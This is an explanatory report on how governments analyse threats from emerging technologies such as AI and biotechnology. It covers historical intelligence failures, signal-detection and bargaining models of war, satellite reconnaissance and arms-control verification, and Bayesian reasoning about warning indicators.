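# Government intelligence analysis of emerging technology and conflict risks

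## What intelligence analysis is and where it goes wrong

Intelligence analysis means judging what foreign states and groups can do, what they intend and what may happen next, usually from information that is incomplete and that someone has tried to hide. Analysts write for presidents, ministers, military commanders and senior officials. Their subjects include the strength of armies, the progress of weapons programmes and, more recently, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The hope is that sound analysis will help governments prepare early for real dangers and keep them from going to war over threats that do not exist. How much improving analysis could help depends on where it now fails, because a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another and can even make it worse.

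### What analysts do

Intelligence work begins with collecting information, either from secret sources (agents, intercepted messages and satellites) or from open ones. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004), the report of Britain's official inquiry into its pre-war intelligence, divides the work that follows into three steps. Validation checks whether a source had access to the facts, and whether he could be inventing them or the other side could be feeding him information. Analysis examines the content of separate reports and assembles them into strands, each on a subject such as a weapons programme or a military operation. Assessment decides what the strands mean when some of the reports do not fit. Butler warned that in this last step people are tempted to select whatever supports the conclusion they had already reached.

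Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister, compares analysis to finding and fitting the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the whole picture while pieces are still missing. In American usage, "analysis" covers both, and this report uses the word that way. All-source analysis draws on every kind of information available, secret and open.

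Diplomats also report on foreign governments, but they negotiate with them and carry out policy too, which gives them a stake in what they report. Academics may know a country or a science far better than any official. Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning* recounts that the United States built its first large analytic staff from university scholars in 1941. But scholars choose their own questions, can wait for the evidence, and rarely study people who plant false documents. An analyst answers a decision maker's questions on the decision maker's timetable, has access to secrets, and is supposed to have no preference about what the government then does.

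Much of this work involves judging capabilities and intentions, which need different evidence. A capability is what a state or group could do with the people, equipment and knowledge it has or will soon have. An intention is what its leaders have decided to do, or would decide if circumstances changed. Capabilities mostly take months or years to build and leave physical traces, while intentions are known to only a few people and can change overnight, sometimes in response to the analyst's own government. Ford (1993), a former acting chairman of the main US body for joint assessments, notes in *Estimative Intelligence* that analysts often do not know about the most sensitive American moves to which a foreign leader may be reacting.

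Ford's account of Korea shows what happens when analysts answer only one of the two questions. In a memorandum on North Korea's current capabilities, issued on 19 June 1950, the CIA judged that the North was strong enough to take limited objectives, including Seoul, in a short campaign. A few junior analysts wanted to include a serious warning of invasion, but the final text left out intentions. North Korea invaded six days later. The CIA was partly right, since Seoul fell within days, but officials could not have learned from the memorandum whether to expect a war.

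### The main bodies

The United States has 18 intelligence organisations. Two are independent (the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI), nine belong to the Department of Defense and seven belong to other departments, according to ODNI's *Members of the IC*. ODNI, created after the September 11 attacks of 2001, coordinates the others. Its National Intelligence Council writes joint assessments for all the agencies. The most formal of these is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement on a major question that records where agencies disagree.

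In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee brings together senior people from across government to review and endorse assessments, most of them drafted by the Joint Intelligence Organisation. One official heads the organisation and chairs the committee. Under its published role, the committee covered scientific and technical matters, and its chairman was responsible for making sure it gave warning. The profession is small. The Joint Intelligence Organisation counts a little over 1,700 analysts across the British government.

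Canada's counterpart was the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. In 2024 its officials told a public inquiry that it provided policy-neutral, all-source strategic assessments (Foreign Interference Commission, *Interview Summary*). Canada has since reorganised, and a National Security Council Secretariat now produces the assessments, according to the Privy Council Office's *National Security and Intelligence*. Its assistant secretary is the country's Head of Assessment.

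The Canadian secretariat had also set up an emerging technology group to follow artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Both are good examples of what analysts mean by emerging technology, which is technology that is changing too fast for anyone to judge its military or harmful uses from past experience. Much of it is dual-use, with civilian as well as military or harmful applications. This makes capability a weaker guide to intention than usual. A well-equipped biology laboratory is evidence that a state could make a weapon, but only weak evidence that it intends to.

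### From question to action

For analysis to change anything, someone has to ask the right question, the relevant information has to reach an analyst, and the analyst has to make a sound judgement. That judgement then has to reach someone with the power to act, in time and in words they understand, and they have to act on it. The US National Academies have observed that analytic judgements are no better than the weakest link in the chain of analysis behind them. The same is true of this longer chain, which has failed at each link at some point in the past.

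| Link | How it fails | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Nobody asks, or the question is too narrow | The CIA memorandum of June 1950 covered what North Korea could do and left out what it meant to do |
| Information | Collectors gather too little, or gather falsehoods | Britain's foreign intelligence service lacked direct access to its main source on Iraqi mobile biological laboratories (Butler) |
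| Judgement | Analysts misread what they have | Allan Pinkerton, a detective turned Union intelligence chief, grossly overestimated Confederate troop numbers in 1861–62 (Ford) |
| Delivery | The judgement arrives late, or without its caveats | The British government's 2002 public dossier on Iraq lost the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was (Butler) |
| Action | The reader ignores a sound judgement | Some National Intelligence Estimates were accurate but found nobody listening (Ford) |

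Pinkerton's case matters for hiring because he was very good at catching Confederate spies, which resembled his old job, but had little background for estimating the size of an army.

### Pearl Harbor

The best-studied failure occurred at several links at once. On 7 December 1941, Japanese submarines and carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet and bases in Hawaii. Nobody in the US defence establishment had suspected that the force was there. Northridge estimates in *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA study of the misjudgement, that the attack crippled the American ability to strike back for more than a year.

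The surprise at Pearl Harbor is hard to explain as a shortage of information, because American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes (Wohlstetter, 1962). In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the California research institute RAND, explained the surprise by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are evidence of the danger that is really coming, and noise is the surrounding evidence that is irrelevant, contradictory or points elsewhere. Some signals suggested that Japan might strike Pearl Harbor. But other reports, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her findings, suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier alerts that had come to nothing had lowered the Americans' guard.

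American planners also misjudged Japan's intentions. They found it hard to believe that Japan would begin a war it could not hope to win, in effect guessing what another government would do by asking what would be sensible for it. Northridge blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. It was also nobody's job to bring the information together. In August 1941 the government was recruiting the historian Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's estimates office. He wrote to his mother that month that a great deal of information was reaching the military, the FBI and the State Department, but that nobody yet had the training or the desire to coordinate it for high policy.

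Delivery and action also went wrong. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders what it called a war warning, but the targets it named were in South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii took a parallel message as a reason to guard against sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together, which made them easier to bomb. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling broadened the idea of surprise to include such failures. In a passage that SKMurphy quotes, he includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and people who cannot act until they are sure the occasion calls for it, by which time it is usually too late. Schelling thought the greater danger was a routine preoccupation with a few familiar threats, which he called a "poverty of expectations" in a passage that Powell's reprints.

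Working analysts have trouble using the distinction between signals and noise because it becomes clear only after an attack. In November 1941, the report about Panama looked much like the one about Pearl Harbor, and telling analysts to pay attention to signals would not have helped. The case does show that a government can have good information and still be unprepared, so collecting more information is not a dependable remedy by itself.

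### Missed threats and false alarms

An analyst deciding whether to raise an alarm can be wrong in two ways. A missed threat is a real danger that analysts failed to judge likely. A false alarm is a danger they judged likely that was not real or did not come. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, shows why the two are tied together, using a theory that grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar. (In this theory "signal" means the event itself, such as an attack, where Wohlstetter meant a clue to it.)

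Evidence comes in degrees, but an analyst either raises the alarm or does not. So there has to be a threshold, a strength of evidence above which the analyst warns. Two rates describe the result. The hit rate is the share of real threats that draw a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that also draw one. Lower the threshold and both rise; raise it and both fall. The analyst's actual power to tell threats from harmless situations is a separate quantity, which McClelland measures as

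d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero is guessing.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 tense situations arise, 10 of them will end in an attack, and the analysts have a d′ of 1.5.

| Threshold for warning | Attacks warned of | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
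| Low | 9 | 1 | 495 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 224 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 66 |

The analysts in all three rows are equally skilled and differ only in which mistake they fear more. Reducing both kinds of error requires a higher d′, which comes from better information or better reasoning about it. At a d′ of 2.5, the analysts could still catch 8 of the 10 attacks while raising about 40 false alarms instead of 224. The example also shows why McClelland rejects the percentage of correct calls as a measure, because an analyst who never warned of anything would be right 99% of the time.

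Waiting is another way to get better information, but it leaves the decision maker less time to act. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision-analysis paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, presents the analyst's central choice as whether to alert the decision maker now or wait until the situation is clearer.

McClelland suspects that after a notorious missed threat or false alarm, people shift their threshold for raising an alarm so far that they make the opposite error. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Americans had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile. Fourteen months later, in the same waters, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Similarly, intelligence agencies missed the attacks of 11 September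 2001 and soon afterwards raised a false alarm over Iraq's weapons. Experiments in other settings show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of one kind of error get worse. The evidence for intelligence agencies is weaker, because two pairs of disasters chosen in hindsight cannot establish a pattern, but analysts probably shift theirs too. The direction of the shift may also differ between offices. McClelland expects that terrorism analysts have learned to overwarn, because they take the blame for anything they miss, and that analysts of weapons programmes have learned from Iraq to be more reluctant to warn.

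### What analytic capacity means

Analytic capacity is the combination of people, information, methods and access to decision makers that lets a government reach sound judgements and use them. Budgets and staff numbers are the easiest parts to count, but they are poor measures of overall capacity, because more analysts will not help if nobody asks the relevant question or reads the report. RUSI's *Intelligence and the Iraqi Threat* pointed out after the Butler inquiry that Britain's intelligence agencies cost more than £1.5 billion a year and had a much admired Joint Intelligence Committee at the top, yet they still misjudged Iraq. A CIA review of the same failure in the United States concluded that quality would improve only through fundamental changes in collection, analysis, the product itself and dealings with policymakers.

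Intelligence agencies can also lose analytic capacity while keeping most of their analysts. The National Intelligence Council relies on other agencies, especially the CIA, for much of its drafting. *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, found that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 during a feud with ODNI. The council had also had its staff cut. Its output slowed, and five current and former officials said it produced no assessment focused on the war in Iran. ODNI disputes the wider picture and says the number of assessments is close to its historical trend. A later version of the story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds one official's account that the CIA has begun co-authoring some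 assessments again. But on 23 November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) still found the agency reluctant to lend the council staff. The CIA's analysts kept writing their own assessments throughout the dispute, so a headcount would have missed much of what decision makers lost.

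## Deciding whether better analysis would lower the risk

Better analysis can prevent wars only if ignorance helps to cause them. Political scientists have a well-developed argument that it does, which also shows where more information would help, where it would change nothing and where it would make war more likely. The evidence from real disputes is more limited. The benefit of analyzing dangerous technologies has to be estimated separately, because it depends mostly on what a government does after a warning.

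### How ignorance can cause a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments sometimes fight even though war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or influence it would produce. He finds two explanations convincing. Governments may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain once circumstances change, which he calls a commitment problem.

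A lack of information is not enough by itself to explain war, because governments could ask each other what they intend. Fearon wonders why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. A government in a weak position gains by claiming a strong one, so its rivals discount whatever it says. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) questions the usual assumption that strong states would always reveal their strength if they could, since an opponent who learns of it can prepare countermeasures. Mobilising troops is more believable than talking, but it also brings war closer. Through intelligence, a government can learn things that its rival did not choose to reveal.

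Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A knows which it is, but B considers the two equally likely. B offers A a share of the prize, and A either accepts or fights.

A will accept any offer worth at least as much to it as fighting. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to a strong A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to a weak A, so B's only sensible offers are 60 and 30. If B offers 30 and A is strong, A fights. B wins that war with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B.

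| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A accepts, B keeps 40 | A accepts, B keeps 40 | 40 |
| 30 | A accepts, B keeps 70 | A fights, B expects 20 | 45 |

B does better on average by offering 30. A strong A refuses, so the chance of war is 50%. B is rationally accepting that risk in return for a good chance of a settlement in which it concedes less. Fearon shows that a state will do this under very broad conditions, as long as its own costs of fighting are not too large.

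Now suppose B has an intelligence service that reports whether A is strong or weak. If B believes that A is strong with probability q, an offer of 30 gives B an average of 70(1 − q) + 20q = 70 − 50q. That is more than the safe 40 whenever q is below 0.6, so B will raise its offer only if a report pushes q above 0.6.

If the reports are right 80% of the time, a report of strength raises q to 0.8, so B offers 60 and there is no war. A report of weakness lowers q to 0.2, so B offers 30, which leads to war only if the report is wrong. Half of the reports indicate weakness, and a fifth of those are wrong, so the chance of war is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. But if the reports are right only 55% of the time, q becomes either 0.55 or 0.45. Both are below 0.6, so B offers 30 either way, and the chance of war stays at 50%.

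| Accuracy of reports | q after a report of strength | q after a report of weakness | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 17.5% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, an improvement that stops short of 60% accuracy does not change the chance of war, while one that just passes 60% cuts it from 50% to about 20%. No real government could calculate its own threshold, but the example shows that a modest gain in accuracy may not lower the risk, because information matters only when it changes a decision.

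### When more information makes war likelier

The same intelligence service makes war more likely if we change only B's initial belief, so that it thinks A is strong with probability 0.7. Without reports, B offers 60 and there is no war. With reports that are 80% accurate, B is told that A is weak 38% of the time. It then lowers its probability that A is strong to about 0.37 and offers only 30. In 14% of all cases, B gets this report but A is strong, and the two states fight. B still gains from the service, because its average share rises from 40 to 44.4. A government can therefore be right to want better intelligence for its own purposes even when it makes war more likely.

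*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, a country that considers every chance of victory equally likely receives one unreliable report before it makes its demand. If the combined cost of war is a fifth of the prize, the risk of war under Fey's formulas is 80% with no report, 84% after an unfavorable report and 67% after a favorable one. The average risk with a report is about 76%, so a single report can raise the risk even where gathering reports lowers it on average. With unlimited reports the risk falls to zero, but Fey shows that it can rise along the way, even after many reports.

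Governments can also be unsure of their own interests. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which each side decides how far to escalate before giving way, while the danger of a disaster neither wants keeps growing. If both sides better understand what winning would be worth to them, one is more likely to give way before disaster strikes. If the two sides start out unequal and only one learns more, peace can become less likely. Few intelligence agencies study what a dispute is worth to their own government, so ordinary reforms of foreign analysis would miss this gain.

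Agencies also have to report information to the leader honestly. In *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a very early draft, Davis (2021) shows how an agency that favours war more than its leader does could cause one by exaggerating the country's strength, even if the leader knew everything about the enemy.

Commitment problems are harder for analysts to fix. If a rising state cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger, its rival may prefer to fight now, however well each understands the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops AI far more capable than humans, and treats commitment problems as the larger danger. If that is right, better estimates of a rival's AI progress could even increase the fear of falling behind, unless they also help each government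 check that the other is keeping a bargain.

### Satellites and disputes, 1950 to 2010

Reconnaissance satellites offer a test of the theory because they gave some governments a great deal of new information about others. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 according to which of them had such satellites. They studied only militarised disputes with high casualties, which leaves out most border incidents and shows of force. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. They report in an article for the Lowy Institute that the finding holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

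Their explanation is based on satellites being hard to hide and hard to block. A government that learns of a weakness from a secret agent is tempted to save it for an attack, because the enemy would repair the weakness if it found out. Everyone knows about satellites, so a would-be attacker expects to lose the advantage of surprise, and the two sides can bargain with that in mind. This fits Fearon's theory well and suggests that information both sides know about promotes peace more than a secret advantage does.

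States with reconnaissance satellites differ from other states in many ways that could also explain why they have fewer serious disputes. They are richer and more powerful, and nearly all of the early owners had nuclear weapons, which give an enemy a separate reason to avoid a major war. The superpowers also acquired their satellites at about the time that each was building forces able to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers measure well. The finding about attackers adds to the doubt, because if satellites kept the peace mainly by warning the target, it is less obvious why an attacker's own satellites should make serious disputes rarer. Early and Gartzke answer that a visible advantage tends to win concessions without a fight. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if satellite owners avoided bloody disputes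 with each other for other reasons.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since states with dangerous neighbours have the most reason to buy satellites. Accidents such as launch failures would make a better test, because they leave a state without information it had planned to have, for reasons unrelated to its disputes.

*A Spy in the Fold*, a doctoral dissertation by Dictus, examines a single government instead. It analyses the text of the President's Daily Brief, the summary that US intelligence prepares for the president, from 1961 to 1973. High-grade intelligence in the briefs was associated with a likelihood of crisis events 7.5 to 14 percentage points lower. This finding bears more directly on what analysis contributes, because the president received the material. But crises may affect the quality of the briefs rather than the reverse, since secret sources may be easier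 to use in quiet periods and briefers may have to rely on press reports once events move fast.

Both studies suggest that better information tends to go with less conflict, but neither provides strong enough evidence to estimate how many wars better analysis would prevent. Being watched also does not stop every attacker. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, weeks after Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that the loss of surprise "could give Putin pause".

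### The missile gap and checkable treaties

After the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead they called the missile gap. In a February 1960 memorandum, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles able to reach the United States as early as 1961, according to Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*. That August, after a dozen failed missions, the US Corona programme recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 the American estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25 missiles, and it was the United States that had a large lead.

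An earlier fear about Soviet bombers had shown that getting the facts was not enough. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed no sign of the expected bomber fleet. But the flights broke international law, so President Eisenhower could not reveal where the evidence came from. Congress doubted the CIA's figures and kept defence spending high.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that the satellites ended serious American talk of attacking the Soviet Union before the Soviets grew too strong. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US bomber force, did urge the president to consider a first strike, and President Truman's journals show that he thought about one. But much of this evidence comes from the early 1950s, and by 1960 the United States had lived through years of alarming estimates without attacking. The photographs removed one reason for a preventive war, but this doesn't mean that such a war was likely.

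Governments could not accept limits on missiles unless they could tell whether the other side was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the failed American-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers in 1964 with the similar talks that led to the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements in 1972. It attributes the difference to satellites, which by then were good enough to count missiles in fixed silos without inspectors on the ground. The paper finds the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build and are nearly impossible to hide, but made no such agreement on aircraft, because factories could quickly switch from making civilian planes to making bombers.

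A third country's satellites can also help. In 1990, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, US envoy Robert Gates promised both governments that American satellites would monitor their compliance and that he would share the results. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) cites an account that credits his mission's success to this promise and to his warning about the damage a war would do. Satellites also keep working when cooperation ends. In 2023, for example, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

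Arms control does not always prevent war. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, but they did not prevent the Second World War.

### What the photographs could not show

Satellite images are good for counting missiles but much less useful for learning what the people who control those missiles fear. In November 1983, when relations with Moscow were already very bad, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. During the exercise, some Soviet forces, including air units in East Germany and Poland, went on higher alert. In May 1984, a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent, and it explained much of their alarm as an attempt to influence Western opinion.

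The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the episode in 1990, and the US government declassified the report in 2015. The board concluded that the Soviet fear was probably genuine and that the 1984 estimate had dismissed it too confidently. It found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without knowing it. American officers in Europe had chosen not to raise their own alert in response to the Soviet moves. The board thought this decision was right, but that the officers had made it on instinct, without intelligence that explained what they were seeing.

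The historian Simon Miles disputed the board's account in 2020, arguing from archives in the former Eastern bloc that Soviet leaders were not close to expecting an attack. If he is right, the 1984 estimate was less mistaken than the board believed. Even so, the analysts claimed more certainty than their evidence allowed, on a question where an error could have been catastrophic. The practical lesson is that someone should assess how a rival will see a government's own exercises and deployments before they happen. This takes little effort, but it requires telling analysts about the plans in advance.

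### When knowledge makes a rival less safe

Information about where a rival keeps its weapons can also be used to target them. In September 1961, as estimates of Soviet missiles were shrinking, the White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote a study of a surprise strike on the Soviet nuclear force. President Kennedy never ordered one, but a larger or better hidden Soviet force would have made such a study pointless. The historian Aaron Bateman has used declassified documents to trace how reconnaissance supported more flexible American targeting, both conventional and nuclear, late in the Cold War (Space Policy Institute, *SPI Professor Aaron Bateman Published in The International History Review*, 2024). A state that fears for its weapons may disperse them, prepare to launch them sooner or build more, so better intelligence may make one side feel safer while raising the risk of war.

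Coe and Vaynman explain why the same fear prevents many inspection agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but anything else they see may help their own government in a war. Suppose a treaty would deter cheating only if the chance of catching it were at least 70%, but the inspected state could safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance. The two sides could not reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. If satellites alone gave a 75% chance of catching cheating, the two states could sign a treaty without inspectors.

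In the early 1930s, British ministers opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because, as the navy minister put it, inspectors would see the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. In Iraq, checking that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons meant inspecting his palaces and the office in charge of his personal security while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA had used earlier inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials took this as proof that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the false alarm about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

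Well-designed inspections can verify compliance while exposing fewer unrelated secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. An intelligence agency that uses inspections to gather other secrets may gain something now but make the next agreement impossible.

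Suspicion can also lead directly to war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that states fight preventive wars over a rival's weapons programme only when they are uncertain whether it has one. If they could see every step, they could threaten certain punishment and the rival would not start. Coe and Vaynman accept the logic but add that a rival could usually end the uncertainty by allowing inspections, so it must also have a reason to fear them. This argument for better intelligence assumes that a state can see almost everything its rival does, but a real reform usually offers only a modest improvement. An agency that becomes good enough to notice suspicious sites, but not to tell what they are for, may give its government more reasons to strike.

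Accurate detection does not always keep the peace, because it can make an attack possible. In 2007, Israel correctly identified a secret reactor in Syria and bombed it. The strike did not lead to a wider war, and it may have prevented a more dangerous one later.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the dilemma that dual-use technology creates for arms control, since states want to limit its military uses without giving up the civilian ones. Inspectors have to look closely to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and they may learn commercial as well as military secrets in the process.

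### Estimating the gain for a dangerous technology

A government that wants to know what better analysis of such technologies is worth can multiply three probabilities. Suppose that its analysts detect a dangerous programme in time with probability 0.5, that officials act on the warning with probability 0.4, and that the action works with probability 0.5. Analysis then removes

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

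or 10% of the risk. If a reform raises detection to 0.7, analysis removes 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14%. Most agencies would regard that reform as a great success, and it would still leave 86% of the original risk in place.

These numbers are invented, but working through them shows which questions to ask before spending money. If detection stayed at 0.5 and the chance that officials act rose from 0.4 to 0.6, 15% of the risk would be removed, slightly more than with the improvement in detection. An office that already detects most dangers may therefore gain more from better access to ministers than from more analysts. The three probabilities also affect each other. Earlier warnings leave more time to respond, so if better detection also raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the total reduction in risk would be about 17%. But if the office detected more by lowering its threshold,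 officials might grow tired of false alarms. If they acted on fewer than about 29% of its warnings, the gain from better detection would disappear.

Analysts should get credit for detecting only the dangers that nobody else would have reported in time, because scientific papers, company advertising and journalism can also reveal them. If outsiders would have given half of the warnings anyway, and officials would have listened to them just as readily, the 14% falls to 7%.

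The benefit also depends on the size of the underlying risk. If the technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, moving from 10% to 14% lowers that chance by 0.2 percentage points. For a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, this would easily justify the salaries of a few dozen analysts. But false alarms could cancel out such a small reduction. If the more alert office also raised the chance of a needless and equally destructive war by 0.2 percentage points over the same period, the reform would have no net benefit.

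## Choosing what to watch and finding the information

If a reform raises the chance of detecting a dangerous programme from 0.5 to 0.7, as in the example above, much of the gain has to come from looking in better places. No government can watch every foreign laboratory, factory and data centre, so its analysts have to decide which developments would matter most, what signs each would leave, and who could see them.

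### From a worry to a question

Officials usually begin with a worry that is too broad to investigate. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies published their yearly list of threats, announced in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the list calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", notes its use in recent conflicts to influence targeting, and identifies China as the most capable competitor. Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) notes that the list also includes quantum computing as a critical emerging technology.

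An analyst needs a question that names an actor, a capability and a date, and whose answer would affect a decision. Whether AI is a defining technology is too broad a question to guide the collection of information. A more useful question is whether, by the end of 2028, China's armed forces will have thousands of drones that can pick and attack targets without an operator. The answer would help a defence ministry decide when to order defences against them.

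The analyst then works backwards. To field such drones, China would need suitable chips, a factory, software trained on realistic images, exercises in which units practise with them, and an order from someone senior. Each might leave a detectable sign. For instance, a satellite might photograph the exercises, and procurement notices might mention the chips. Such a sign is an indicator if it is more likely when the feared development is under way than when it is not. Finally, the analyst asks collectors to look for the indicators that nobody is watching yet.

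Intelligence collectors cannot meet every request, so governments rank the requests. The United States does this in a classified document called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. Whether a threat appears on a published list can depend on more than how dangerous it is. Defense One found that the 2026 U.S. threat assessment did not meaningfully mention AI's role in election interference and disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. The agencies may still be following the subject, but analysts who want intelligence collected on it now have a harder case to make.

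### Six kinds of technological surprise

A list of questions built only from familiar threats will miss unfamiliar ones. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, offers a checklist of six categories of surprise. It defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns a government's core planning assumptions, alters a strategic field and requires a major response. The last column of the table suggests where an analyst might look for each category.

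| Category | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin | Where signs might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of revolutionary science | The discovery in 1982 of prions, infectious agents without DNA or RNA | Other laboratories repeating the result |
| Timing | The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 | Materials, equipment and construction |
| New applications | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine | Soldiers' improvisations and bulk orders of civilian goods |
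| Fast diffusion | Smartphones and large language models | Sales, downloads and prices |
| Long-run effects | Asbestos, which turned out to cause cancer | Health and economic statistics |
| Compounding effects | The internet, once people had cheap computers and phones | Progress in several fields at once |

The categories overlap, as Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge, and they are not equally useful to an intelligence agency. The printing press, another of their examples of long-run effects, took about 50 years to spread across Europe, which is longer than any collection plan covers. Reports of revolutionary science are also hard to act on early, because a real breakthrough looks much like a mistake at first. Cold fusion, for example, would have transformed energy production, but other laboratories could not reproduce it.

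The timing and new applications of known technologies deserve the most attention from analysts trying to prevent a war or a catastrophe, because they give analysts something definite to look for. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the greatest risks to come from unplanned uses of technology and their long-term effects, rather than from failing to forecast a specific advance. They also note that whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers react. Analysts therefore need to know their own government's assumptions as well as what foreigners are building.

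### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that analysts are watching 1,000 foreign laboratories, of which 20, or 2%, belong to a secret weapons programme. A certain sign, such as heavy security, appears at 80% of the weapons laboratories and 10% of the others. If a laboratory shows the sign, the probability that it belongs to the programme is

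(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14%

Sixteen of the 20 weapons laboratories show the sign, but so do 98 of the 980 innocent ones. The sign is eight times as common at weapons laboratories, yet most of the laboratories that show it are innocent because there are so many more innocent laboratories.

Suppose a second sign, such as a lack of scientific publications, is as strong as the first. If the two signs are independent, meaning that within each group a laboratory is equally likely to have the second whether or not it has the first, about 13 weapons laboratories and 10 innocent ones will show both. Finding both signs therefore raises the probability that a laboratory is a weapons laboratory from 14% to 57%. If analysts look for the second sign and do not find it, the probability falls to about 3.5%, but if they have not looked, it stays at 14%.

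Real signs are seldom independent. A drug company with a valuable secret may hire guards and also forbid its scientists to publish. Suppose that, among laboratories with heavy security, 60% of the innocent ones and 90% of the weapons laboratories publish nothing. Each sign alone is as strong as before, but the two together now bring the probability to only 20%.

| Signs seen | Weapons laboratories | Innocent laboratories | Probability of a weapons programme |
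|---|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Heavy security | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both signs, independent | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| Both signs, linked by secrecy | 14.4 | 58.8 | 20% |

An analyst who treats linked signs as independent will raise false alarms with great confidence. In the extreme case, two reports reach the analyst from the same informant by different routes, and the second adds nothing, though it may look like confirmation. Analysts can reduce the problem by choosing signs with different causes, such as a purchase of unusual equipment and a change in what the staff do.

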